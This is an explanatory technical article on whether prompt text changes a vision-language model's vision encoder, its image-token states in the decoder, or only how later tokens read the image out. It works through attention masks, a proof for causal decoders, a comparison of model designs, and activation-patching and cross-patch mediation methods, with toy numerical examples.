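# Does text change what a vision-language model represents in an image, or only how it reads the image out?

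## What is being asked, and what are the parts of the model?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Asking a different question about the same picture usually changes the answer, but it is less obvious where in the network the question has its effect.

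Suppose two users give a vision-language model the same image of a red heart and a green triangle. One writes "Focus on the color of each object in the image." The other writes the same sentence with "shape" in place of "color". The model should mention red and green in response to the first prompt, and a heart and a triangle in response to the second. Both prompts come from *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026), which pairs them with similar pictures of coloured shapes.

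The text could make this difference in three places. An encoder change alters activations inside the vision encoder, the network that turns pixels into one vector per image patch. Image-token recoding alters the image-token states, the vectors that the language model (the decoder) holds at the image's positions at each layer, while the encoder's activations stay the same. A readout change affects only how later tokens select and use image information that is the same in both runs.

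As a toy example, suppose the vector at the heart's position holds colour and shape at strength 1 each, so it is (1, 1). Under recoding, the colour prompt might change it to (1.5, 1) and the shape prompt to (1, 1.5). Under a pure readout change, it stays (1, 1) with both prompts, but later tokens draw on the first number under the colour prompt and the second under the shape prompt. The printed answers could be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart researchers have to look inside the model or intervene on it, for instance by activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into another.

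Song and colleagues describe most earlier work as treating visual representations as "static repositories" that the language tokens draw on. They hypothesise instead that language recodes those representations. The two views are partly compatible, since a model could strengthen colour at the heart's position and then also draw on colour more heavily.

The difference determines where to repair a visual error. If a model calls the heart green because its encoder lost the colour, the encoder needs better training. If the image tokens hold the right colour but the answer is still wrong, the fault is in the decoder. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes this second case as information that is present but not surfaced. The difference also determines how far a measurement generalises. A feature found in the image tokens under one question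 will be there under every question if the tokens do not depend on the text, but may be there only under that question if they do.

### From pixels to image tokens

Most current models consist of an encoder, a connector and a decoder, which the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) treats as the usual design.

The encoder is typically a vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by applying the architecture that already dominated language processing to images. The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels with patches of side P gives N = HW/P² patches, so a square image of 336 pixels per side with 14-pixel patches gives 24 × 24 = 576. Each patch is a list of numbers (14 × 14 pixels with three colour channels make 588). A learned matrix maps this list to a vector of fixed length,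 and the model adds a second vector, the position embedding, which encodes the patch's position in the image. The resulting sequence passes through a stack of layers. Each layer combines self-attention, which moves information between patches, with a small feed-forward network that processes every patch separately.

Attention in the encoder runs in both directions, so every patch can draw on every other (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Reading Images Like Texts*). Each patch has its own vector, but that vector can describe more than the patch. After some layers, the vector at a patch on the heart's left edge can hold information about the whole heart, or about the triangle next to it.

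The connector translates the encoder's vectors into the format of the language model's word embeddings. The simplest version, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is in LLaVA, an early open model. It multiplies the encoder's features Z by a single learned matrix W to produce the image tokens H = WZ. Qwen3-VL, a more recent family of open models, instead uses a two-layer network that also merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A 24 × 24 grid of features would become 144 image tokens, each covering four times the area of a single feature. In both designs, the connector computes a fixed function of the encoder's output, so its own output can differ between two prompts only if the encoder's output does. The connector therefore needs no separate entry among the places where text might act.

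Some models do not fit this plan. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) covers several, including Chameleon, BAGEL and Janus-Pro. Chameleon keeps visual and textual tokens in one shared embedding table. BAGEL and Janus-Pro use one stream of visual tokens for understanding images and another for generating them.

### Inside the decoder

The image tokens join the tokens of the request in one sequence. Li and colleagues write the decoder's input as (v₁, …, v_N, t₁, …, t_M), with N image tokens followed by M text tokens, though in some prompts the text comes first. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step for Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, in which the patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embeddings of any other token.

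The decoder keeps updating the vectors at the image positions after the encoder has produced them. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) writes the decoder's state at layer ℓ as a pair, the visual part and the textual part, and each layer transforms both. A decoder with 30 layers therefore produces 30 successive versions of the vector at the heart's position. These versions are the image-token states, and recoding inside the decoder is possible only because the decoder produces them.

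*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of how such updates work. Each token has a residual stream, which is the running sum of its original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. Different directions in the stream's vector space can carry different information, so one vector can hold both colour and shape. What a layer adds remains in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

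Information passes from one token to another through attention heads, several of which run in parallel in every layer. From the state x_i of each token a head computes three vectors by multiplying with learned matrices:

- a query, q_i = W_Q x_i
- a key, k_i = W_K x_i
- a value, v_i = W_V x_i

The head compares the query of the receiving token i with the key of each source token j and converts the results into weights that sum to one, A_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the dimension of the key vectors. It then adds W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j to the residual stream of token i. The decoder, unlike the encoder, has a causal mask that sets the weights of all later tokens to zero. The order of the prompt therefore matters, because image tokens in the decoder can only receive information from text that precedes them.

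Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it carries over. Queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, while the weight matrices W_V and W_O, which are the same for every prompt, determine what it carries over. This separation makes a pure readout change possible. Suppose one head's value matrix picks up the directions that hold colour, and another's picks up the directions that hold shape. The wording of the request affects the states of the text tokens and hence their queries. Under the colour prompt, the colour head could put most of its attention on the heart's position while the shape head puts its attention on some irrelevant token, and under the shape prompt the reverse could happen. The heart's keys and values would be identical in both runs.

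The answer comes from the last position of the input. After the final layer, the unembedding matrix turns the state at that position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure. Information from the image must therefore reach the last position to affect the answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a direct pathway, in which the final token attends to the image tokens, from a text-mediated pathway, in which the question tokens first take up the visual information and the final token then attends to them. A switch between these pathways counts as a readout change, provided the image-token states stay the same.

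Once a question token has added image values to its residual stream, the next layer computes that token's key and value from the new sum, so both depend on the image. Liu, Kamath and colleagues write that vision tokens "do not modify the text keys or values", which seems to rule out this text-mediated pathway, but their statement can hold only within a single layer.

To state the three cases exactly, let x be the image and q the text. Let E(x, q) be all activations in the encoder, and let S(x, q) be the image-token states at all decoder layers. We compare two texts, q₁ and q₂, for the same image x.

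| Case | Encoder activations | Image-token states | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder change | E(x, q₁) ≠ E(x, q₂) | usually differ as a result | may differ |
| Image-token recoding | equal | S(x, q₁) ≠ S(x, q₂) | may differ |
| Pure readout change | equal | equal | differs |

A text-conditioned feature is a direction or unit in the visual representation whose value changes with the text when the image is fixed. The first two rows allow for such features and the third excludes them. A model could recode its image tokens in a way that no later computation uses, so finding a difference in S does not establish that the answer depends on it.

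### What "early" means

Papers in this field often claim that something happens "early", but they mean different things by the word. Li and colleagues use "early" and "shallow" for the first layers of the vision encoder. Song and colleagues use "early" for the first layers of the decoder, which run only after the last encoder layer has finished. In *Steerable Visual Representations*, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) use "early fusion" when text enters anywhere inside the encoder and "late fusion" when text meets the image after it, which makes the whole decoder late. An effect of text in the second decoder layer would therefore be early for Song and colleagues and late for Ruthardt and colleagues, without any disagreement about the facts.

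The word "early" is best used only with the name of the network it refers to. "Early encoder layers" are the first layers of the vision encoder, and "early decoder layers" are the first layers of the language model. "Before the decoder" covers everything up to and including the connector.

In some models, the boundary between what happens before the decoder and what happens inside it is not sharp. Qwen3-VL uses a technique called DeepStack, which takes features from three depths of the encoder, passes them through separate connectors and adds them to the image-token states in the first three decoder layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the original DeepStack adds extra, higher-resolution crops of the image, whereas Qwen3-VL adds features of the same grid of patches from other encoder depths. Other models, such as the one in the *STEP3-VL-10B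 Technical Report* (2026), do not use DeepStack.

The distinction between encoder change and recoding still holds with DeepStack. If the encoder's activations are the same under both prompts, so are the encoder vectors injected into later decoder layers, and any difference between the prompts at an image token must have arisen in the decoder. But DeepStack complicates comparisons across layers within one run. If a researcher finds more visual detail at the fourth decoder layer than at the first, the extra detail may come from encoder vectors injected after the first layer rather than from the decoder's own computation.

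### Language in training and language in the prompt

Language also influences vision through training, since many image encoders learn their weights with the help of text. The best-known example is CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced and which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that an image encoder and a text encoder each turn their input into a vector. Training compares every image in a batch with every text in it, then raises the similarity of the matching pairs and lowers that of the rest. Captions that mention red hearts will therefore push the image encoder to make redness and heart shapes easy to tell apart.

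Developers choose how much of this influence they want. The STEP3-VL-10B team compared a language-aligned encoder with DINOv3, a vision-only one, and chose the language-aligned encoder. Developers also choose whether the encoder keeps learning once it is part of a larger model. Liu, Li and colleagues kept LLaVA's CLIP encoder frozen throughout and trained only the connector and the language model. The Qwen team first trained only Qwen3-VL's connector, then unfroze everything, so errors in answering questions could also change the encoder's weights.

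None of this is an effect of the prompt, because training ends before the first user types a request, and the weights are then the same for the colour prompt and the shape prompt. Ruthardt and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that CLIP and its relative SigLIP use text as a training signal but that users cannot steer their image encoders with text afterwards. A direction in the encoder that closely matches the word "red" is therefore evidence about the captions in the training data. To find out what text does at run time, a researcher has to change only the prompt and keep the weights and the image fixed.

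Training has some effect on what the prompt could do later. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* notes that developers leave image tokens out of the training loss because the model has to predict only text, not the next piece of an image. Training in the decoder therefore shapes the image-token states only by how useful they are for predicting the text that follows. It does not require the states to keep a faithful record of the image or to adapt to the request.

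## Can text reach the visual stages at all?

A model's architecture can rule out some of the three changes without an experiment. Text can alter a vector only if that vector is computed, directly or indirectly, from the text. Most vision-language models use a causal mask and usually receive the image before the question. In that arrangement, the question cannot affect the image tokens, so a change in those tokens cannot explain why two questions about the same image get different answers. Other arrangements do provide a path from the question to the image tokens, and only an experiment can show whether a model uses it.

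### Why a later question cannot alter an image token

Write h_i(ℓ) for the state of token i after decoder layer ℓ, and h_i(0) for the vector with which it enters the decoder. Under a causal mask, each layer computes

h_i(ℓ+1) = F_ℓ(h_1(ℓ), …, h_i(ℓ)),

where F_ℓ stands for everything the layer does, including attention and the feed-forward network. The list of inputs stops at token i because only attention moves information between tokens, and the mask gives every later token a weight of zero. Later tokens do not dilute the remaining weights either. A masked token has a score of −∞, so it adds e^(−∞) = 0 to the sum by which the softmax divides.

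Now run one image with two questions, q₁ and q₂, and keep everything in front of the image the same.

1. On entering the decoder, each image token has the same vector in both runs, because the encoder and the connector received only pixels. Any tokens in front of the image also have the same embeddings.
2. Suppose that after layer ℓ all states up to the last image token agree between the two runs. Then F_ℓ receives identical inputs at each of these positions, so the states after layer ℓ+1 agree as well.
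3. Agreement on entry therefore gives agreement after the first layer, then after the second, and so on to the last.

So S(x, q₁) = S(x, q₂) at every layer, whatever the model's size, weights or training. The words the model generates also come after the image, so they do not change the image tokens either, even when the model reasons at length before answering.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues point out that a model can therefore compute the keys and values of the image tokens once and reuse them for any later text. They call these keys and values a "purely visual representation", which is right in that the question doesn't affect them, but overlooks the effect of any text before the image.

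The argument does not make the image tokens static from one layer to the next. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, trained models of the LLaVA type in which the decoder's attention layers left the image tokens alone, while text tokens could still attend to them. With a decoder of 3 billion parameters, the average score on two vision-centred benchmarks fell from 39.3 to 24.9, and with 7 billion it fell from 45.0 to 40.8. The decoder evidently does useful work on the image tokens, but when the image comes first, it does the same work for every question. (The change also cut the image tokens off from any text in front of them, so the loss may not come entirely from missing attention between patches.)

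### Four tokens in two orders

A simplified example has two image tokens, v₁ and v₂, and two text tokens, t₁ and t₂. Each token's state is a single number, and each layer adds to it the average of the states of all tokens it may attend to, including itself. The starting values are v₁ = 2, v₂ = 4 and t₁ = 0. The value of t₂ depends on the wording, with t₂ = −2 for "color" and t₂ = 10 for "shape".

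Suppose the order is v₁, v₂, t₁, t₂. The first image token can attend only to itself, so it becomes 2 + 2 = 4. The second adds the average of 2 and 4 to its own value and becomes 4 + 3 = 7. Neither sum contains t₂. In the second layer, the image tokens become 8 and 12.5 under both wordings, because they draw only on the 4 and the 7. The last text token does draw on the image, because it adds the average of all four numbers to its own value. It becomes −1 under "color" and 14 under "shape".

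If the text comes first, the order is t₁, t₂, v₁, v₂. The first image token becomes the average of 0, t₂ and 2, which is 2 under "color" and 6 under "shape". The second becomes the average of all four numbers, which is 5 under "color" and 8 under "shape". Moving the text therefore makes recoding possible, even though the image, weights and mask are unchanged.

The table gives the image tokens after one layer, and also applies the averaging rule to two other masks that some models use.

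| Order and mask | v₁ ("color" / "shape") | v₂ ("color" / "shape") |
|---|---|---|
| Image first, causal | 4 / 4 | 7 / 7 |
| Text first, causal | 2 / 6 | 5 / 8 |
| Image first, two-way attention among image tokens only | 5 / 5 | 7 / 7 |
| Image first, two-way attention over image and text | 3 / 6 | 5 / 8 |

In a real model, the size of the difference depends on the weights and could be negligible. Liu, Kamath and colleagues found modest gains in what image tokens encode when relevant text came first.

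### Two-way attention among image tokens

A causal mask suits text, which has a beginning and an end. The patches of an image have no such order, yet under a causal mask the top-left patch can attend to nothing but itself, while the bottom-right patch can attend to the whole picture. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) argues that this conflicts with the vision encoder, in which every patch draws on every other. Several newer designs therefore lift the mask within the image. Kim and colleagues let token i attend to token j if

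j ≤ i, or i and j are both image tokens.

They tested this rule on models that already had separate query, key and value matrices for image tokens. With both decoder sizes, it raised the average score on text and chart reading benchmarks by 1.4 points, from 30.4 to 31.8 and from 32.9 to 34.3. Google's Gemma 3 also uses two-way attention over image tokens, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

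Bidirectional attention among image tokens does not give them access to a question that follows the image, provided the two-way attention is confined to the image. The proof above requires only a group of positions whose tokens cannot attend to anything outside the group. Under a causal mask, the image and everything before it form such a group, and they still do when the image tokens attend to each other freely. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) states that image tokens in Gemma 3 cannot attend to a question that follows the image.

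With several images, the exact rule matters. Suppose a prompt contains image A, then a question, then image B. In Gemma 3 attention is two-way only within one image, so the question cannot reach A. If a developer applied Kim and colleagues' formula to all image tokens in the prompt at once, B could take up the question in the first layer and A could take it up from B in the second. (Their own setup has a single block of image tokens, so the problem does not arise there.)

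### What each design permits

The table sorts the main designs by the changes a user's text could cause at run time. "Yes" means the architecture contains a route for text to cause that change, though a trained model may not rely on it.

| Design | Examples | Encoder change | Image-token recoding | Readout change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | CLIP, SigLIP | No | No decoder | Only in the final comparison |
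| Causal decoder, image before question | LLaVA, Qwen3-VL, InternVL | No | No | Yes |
| Causal decoder, text before image | The same models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causal decoder, two-way within each image | Gemma 3 | No | Only from text before the image | Yes |
| Full attention over image and prompt | PaliGemma, T5Gemma 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-attention to image vectors | Flamingo, Llama 3.2 Vision | No | No | Yes |
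| Query-aware connector | InstructBLIP | No | Yes, already on entry to the decoder | Yes |
| Text-conditioned encoder | SteerViT | Yes | Follows if a decoder is attached | Yes |

**Dual encoders.** CLIP's image vector is the same whatever the caption, so text can change only the similarity score.

*What's in the Image?* (2024) describes how information flows in InternVL2, a causal decoder in which image tokens come first. Information passes from the image to the question and the answer, and from the question to the answer, but never back to the image. If the picture of the red heart and green triangle comes before the request, the heart's image tokens are therefore the same whether the request is to focus on colour or shape.

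**Full attention.** In PaliGemma, an open model from Google, the image tokens come first, the prompt second and the answer last. Image and prompt tokens can all attend to one another, and only the answer has a causal mask. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) write in *PaliGemma* that this lets image tokens "lookahead" at the task and update their representation. *SimVLM* (2021) had earlier described pretraining with two-way attention over a prefix made up of an image and a stretch of text of random length.

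Beyer and colleagues also tested whether it helps to let image tokens attend to the prompt. They pretrained versions with a causal mask on the prompt, and versions with a causal mask on the image tokens too, and both did clearly worse on average after fine-tuning. This fits the idea that image tokens benefit from access to the question, but a causal mask on the prompt also stops its early words from attending to later ones, which could lower the scores by itself.

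T5Gemma 2 also lets the prompt affect image tokens, but it does so in a separate encoder stack that processes both together with two-way attention. A decoder then generates the answer. The encoder stack comes after the vision encoder, which receives only pixels, so any effect of the prompt in this stack counts as image-token recoding, not a change in the vision encoder.

Even when text can reach the image tokens, a task may not depend on it. Gu and colleagues trained a small gate in T5Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 that scores image tokens after the fifth layer and deletes the low-scoring ones to save computation. The states it scores may already contain the question in T5Gemma 2 but cannot in Gemma 3, where the question comes after the image. With 80% of image tokens deleted, the gate beat the strongest rival method by an average of 3.76 points in T5Gemma 2 and 3.55 points in Gemma 3. These similar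 margins suggest that choosing useful image tokens did not require the question. But Gu and colleagues fine-tuned almost every gate on the same benchmark they used to test it, so a gate could learn what that benchmark's questions usually ask about, such as the labels on a chart's axis. The comparison therefore does not show how much text changes the image tokens in T5Gemma 2.

In Flamingo, a cross-attention model DeepMind introduced in 2022, the image vectors never join the token sequence. Extra layers in the language model let text tokens attend to the image vectors, with queries from the text and keys and values from the image. Llama 3.2 Vision works similarly, and 8 of its 40 layers are of this kind (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*). Each of these layers computes its keys and values from the same image vectors.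 The decoder has no image-token states to update, so even text that comes before the image can change only the readout.

**Query-aware connectors.** InstructBLIP (2023) has a connector called the Q-Former, in which a fixed set of learned vectors exchanges information with the words of the instruction and gathers information from the encoder's output. The results enter the decoder as image tokens. Unlike the connectors of LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, the Q-Former can therefore produce different image tokens for two instructions before the first decoder layer runs, even though the encoder's activations are identical. This is recoding by the definitions used here, but studying the decoder's layers would not reveal that it began in the connector. InstructBLIP's predecessor, BLIP-2, also has a Q-Former but does not give it the instruction, so its image tokens do not depend on the instruction.

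**Text-conditioned encoders.** Ruthardt and colleagues' SteerViT reverses Flamingo's arrangement. Inside the vision encoder, image patches supply the queries and text tokens supply the keys and values. It is the only design in the table that lets a prompt change the encoder's activations.

A model's name is not always enough to place it in the table, because a system built on it can change the attention mask. The robot-control model in *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026) builds on Qwen3-VL but uses two-way attention over image and instruction, so the instruction can reach the image tokens, which the standard causal mask would prevent. In the PaliGemma setup of *VLM4VLA* (2026), only the image gets two-way attention, and the robot's instruction follows under a causal mask. The instruction therefore cannot reach the image tokens, although it could in PaliGemma's usual layout.

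### Earlier text, several images and injected features

Prompts that seem to begin with an image often begin with a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes the usual sequence as a system prompt, then the image, then the question. If the system prompt is the same in both runs, the image tokens still do not depend on the question. But if a developer moves the task into the system prompt, for instance by writing "report only colors" there, recoding becomes possible.

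The same applies across turns of a conversation. An image from the first turn keeps its states however long the conversation continues, but an image uploaded in the fifth turn comes after four turns of text and can take up information from all of them. It can also take up information from an earlier image, so a researcher who wants to attribute a difference in its states to text must hold the earlier image fixed as well.

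Some models use sliding-window layers, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. Gemma 3 alternates five such layers with one that covers the whole sequence. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in Gemma 4, an image of about 1,080 tokens can put the text before it out of the question's reach in these layers. When the image was cut to 261 tokens, the question's attention spread over that earlier text. The last tokens of a long image may also be unable to attend to the earlier text in these layers. This would weaken the text's influence on them but not eliminate it, because full-range layers remain and information can also pass along the image in several steps.

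The proof still holds with the encoder features that Qwen3-VL injects into its first decoder layers (DeepStack). The injection only adds a term u_i(ℓ) to F_ℓ, which is the same in both runs because it depends only on the image. The proof would fail if the injected features came from an encoder or connector that receives the text.

### Checking the wiring in practice

Because the proof makes an exact prediction, a researcher can test it on the code actually in use before relying on it.

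1. Run one image with two questions of equal token length, with dropout off and the same image preprocessing.
2. Save the encoder's output, the connector's output and the image-token states after every decoder layer.
3. For each layer, compute the largest relative difference across image tokens, max_i ‖h_i(q₁) − h_i(q₂)‖ / ‖h_i(q₁)‖.
4. Repeat the comparison with the two texts placed before the image.

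For a causal decoder, the differences in step 3 should be zero or close to it. Small differences can appear because questions of unequal length can make a graphics processor add numbers in a different order, which changes how the results are rounded. The 16-bit format common for these models (bfloat16) has a relative rounding error of up to about 0.4%, against about 0.000006% for 32-bit numbers, so repeating the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic can separate rounding error from a real effect. If the difference nearly vanishes, it was rounding error, but if it stays about the same size, information from the text is reaching the visual stages.

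Where a difference first appears helps to locate its cause. A difference in the encoder's output suggests unequal preprocessing or an encoder that receives text, and one that begins at the connector suggests a query-aware connector. A difference that begins in the decoder may come from a missing mask or from reading the wrong positions. Some software moves images to the start of the prompt regardless of the order the user chose, so printing the final token sequence is a useful check.

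Methods that delete image tokens to save time can let the question affect the image tokens that remain, even when the mask is strictly causal. Gu and colleagues tested a version of one such method, FastV, that ranks image tokens by how much attention they receive from the whole input, including the question. Two questions can therefore lead to the deletion of different tokens. The remaining image tokens can then attend to different tokens in later layers, so their states can differ. Gu and colleagues' own gate does not have this effect in Gemma 3 if it deletes every token below a fixed score, because its scores in that model do not depend on a question that comes after the image.

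Step 4 checks that the measurement works. When the text comes first, a causal decoder should normally show a clear difference at the image tokens. If it doesn't, the code may be saving the wrong vectors. In Flamingo-style models, by contrast, the image vectors should stay the same in both orders.

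## How can patching tell a changed representation from a changed readout?

In models where text can affect the image tokens, comparing the tokens' states under two prompts shows whether the text changed them, but not whether the answer depends on the change. To test that, researchers run the model on one prompt and replace some of its activations with those from a run on the other prompt.

### Mediation analysis

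The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides the effect of a cause among the routes by which it acts. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a drug that acts on a disease but also gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly through aspirin, which is called the mediator.

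In a neural network, the treatment is a change to the input and the mediator is an internal component. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. In their example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of this rise passed through a particular neuron, they ran the "man" sentence with the neuron held at its value from the "nurse" run, and the "nurse" sentence with the neuron set to its value from the "man" run. They could do this because a researcher can rerun a network on the same sentence and set any neuron to any value, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

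Let y(q, z) be the output for input q when the mediator has the value z. Let z₁ and z₂ be the mediator's values in ordinary runs on q₁ and q₂. Then

- total effect: TE = y(q₂, z₂) − y(q₁, z₁)
- natural direct effect: NDE = y(q₂, z₁) − y(q₁, z₁)
- natural indirect effect: NIE = y(q₁, z₂) − y(q₁, z₁)

(Vig and colleagues also divide each difference by the original output, because their ratios varied widely between sentences.)

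In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In other models they may not, because the mediator's new value can have a larger effect under the new input than under the old one. For GPT-2's attention heads, the sum was close to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the network is so non-linear.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the same idea to factual recall. Their procedure, causal tracing, has three runs:

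1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle". The researchers save all activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", and the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the state of one token at one layer with its clean value. Everything after that point runs normally.

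If P is the probability of the correct word in each run, the total effect is TE = P_clean − P_corrupted and the indirect effect of the restored state is IE = P_restored − P_corrupted. Dividing one by the other gives a restoration score:

R = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch recovered nothing, and 1 means that it recovered the clean answer completely.

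In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the correct word by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall the fact at that token. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the averaging and found a less stable pattern, so a single map of restoration scores is weak evidence for a precise location.

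Causal tracing is one form of activation patching. In general, activation patching can use two ordinary runs on meaningful inputs, without added noise.

### First uses on vision-language models

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2. In BLIP, the question's tokens take up information from the image vectors through cross-attention, and a separate decoder then produces the answer. They added noise to all 577 image vectors and restored the state of one token at one layer. The questions were about colour, and BLIP answered 80% of them correctly.

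In the question encoder, patching had a marked effect only at the last of the 12 layers. Palit and colleagues suggest that the model may process image and question separately until the last layer, or that the last layers may override what earlier layers contributed. Their experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because a clean state inserted at the third layer takes in the corrupted image again at each later layer. Its effect can therefore fade even if the third layer normally contributes a great deal. They also patched only question and answer tokens, so the experiment does not test whether text changes the image vectors.

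*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaced the noise with meaningful changes, using pairs of images that differ in content and swapping a word in the text for a related one. It cites Zhang and Nanda's warning that adding noise to embeddings can produce illusory results. A swapped word gives the model the kind of input it normally receives.

### Swapping the image and swapping the text

Once both runs use meaningful inputs, a researcher has to choose what differs between them.

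Salazar and colleagues keep the question fixed and swap the image. Suppose the correct answer is y₁ for the first picture and y₂ for the second. They run the model on the first picture, insert the states of some group of tokens from the second, and compute

R = (P_patched(y₂) − P₁(y₂)) / (P₂(y₂) − P₁(y₂)),

where P₁ and P₂ come from the two unpatched runs. A high score for the image tokens at some layer shows that, at that depth, they hold visual information the answer still depends on. But the text is identical in both runs, so an image swap cannot reveal what the text does.

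Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, keep the image fixed and swap the text. For a picture of a blue strawberry, one prompt asks what colour this strawberry is, and the other asks what colour a strawberry usually is. The researchers measure the logit difference D = logit(red) − logit(blue), where a logit is a word's score before the softmax. They copy activations from a source run into a target run and compute

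R = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target).

A text swap is the right comparison for finding out what text does to visual processing, but what it can show also depends on which tokens are patched. Lietzow and colleagues patch only the last token. This shows at which layers the text's effect reaches that token, but not whether it came through the image tokens. One of their models is PaliGemma, whose usual layout lets the prompt alter the image tokens. They report that PaliGemma's important heads differ between the two prompts in the content they take up, not in how they divide attention between image and text. Either recoded image tokens or question tokens with different content would produce that pattern.

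### The cross-patch

To separate the two routes, a researcher can treat the image-token states as the mediator. Take one image x and two texts q₁ and q₂. Let S₁ and S₂ be the image-token states at all decoder layers in the ordinary runs on q₁ and q₂. Write D(q, S) for the logit difference between two possible answers when the model runs on text q with its image-token states held at S. Besides the two ordinary runs, the cross-patch has two mixed ones:

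- The representation run, D(q₁, S₂), keeps the original text but inserts the image-token states from the run on the other text. The new text can affect the answer only through the image tokens.
- The readout run, D(q₂, S₁), uses the new text but holds the image-token states from the original run. The new text can affect the answer only by routes that leave the image tokens unchanged.

The change from D(q₁, S₁) to the representation run is the natural indirect effect, and the change from D(q₁, S₁) to the readout run is the natural direct effect. Whatever is left of the total effect is the interaction:

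interaction = D(q₂, S₂) − D(q₂, S₁) − D(q₁, S₂) + D(q₁, S₁).

For a causal decoder that receives the image before the text, S₁ equals S₂, so the representation run changes nothing and the readout run gives the whole effect. Running the test on such a model is a good way to find errors in the code.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model receives an image of the red heart. The prompt contains an instruction before the image to focus on shape (q₁) or on colour (q₂), and a later request for a one-word description of the heart. D is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "heart", so it is negative when "heart" has the higher logit.

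| Instruction | Image-token states from | D | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape run | −2.0 | none |
| Shape | Colour run | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Colour | Shape run | +1.0 | 3.0 |
| Colour | Colour run | +2.0 | 4.0 |

The representation run accounts for 0.8 of the 4.0 rise in D, or 20%. The recoded image tokens shift the output towards "red", but not enough to change the answer under the shape instruction. The readout run accounts for 3.0, or 75%, and changes the answer from "heart" to "red" with the image tokens unchanged. The remaining 0.2, or 5%, is interaction, because the recoding adds 0.8 under the shape instruction but 1.0 under the colour instruction, where D rises from 1.0 to 2.0.

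A simple mechanism would produce these numbers. Suppose the heart's position holds colour and shape at strength 1 each, and D is the colour strength times one weight minus the shape strength times another. Under the shape instruction, the weights are 1 and 3, so D = 1 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −2. The colour instruction raises the stored colour to 1.8 and changes the weights to 1.25 and 0.25, so D = 1.25 × 1.8 − 0.25 × 1 = 2. Changing only the stored colour gives D = 1.8 − 3 = −1.2, and changing only the weights gives D = 1.25 − 0.25 = 1. The interaction arises because the stronger colour is multiplied by a higher weight.

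The shares depend slightly on the starting point. Starting from the colour run, inserting the shape run's image tokens lowers D by 1.0, while changing the instruction and keeping the original image tokens lowers it by 3.2. Researchers should therefore report results for patching in both directions, as Lietzow and colleagues do.

The interaction can also account for the whole effect. Suppose the colour instruction adds a marker at the heart's position and also makes later tokens attend to that marker. Neither change does anything without the other, so both mixed runs would stay at −2 and show no effect, even though the two changes together have an effect of 4.

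### What the two routes include

The readout run also includes effects unrelated to the image. The word "color" in an instruction may raise the score of every colour word, including "red", whatever the picture shows. One control is to make the same text change with a picture that contains no heart and nothing red. If D still rises by 1.0, that part of the 3.0 is probably purely linguistic. A coarser check is to remove the image. When Salazar and colleagues did this on their synthetic tasks, the accuracy of their main model, a version of Qwen3-VL, fell from 100% to about 25%, so the wording alone did not reveal the answers.

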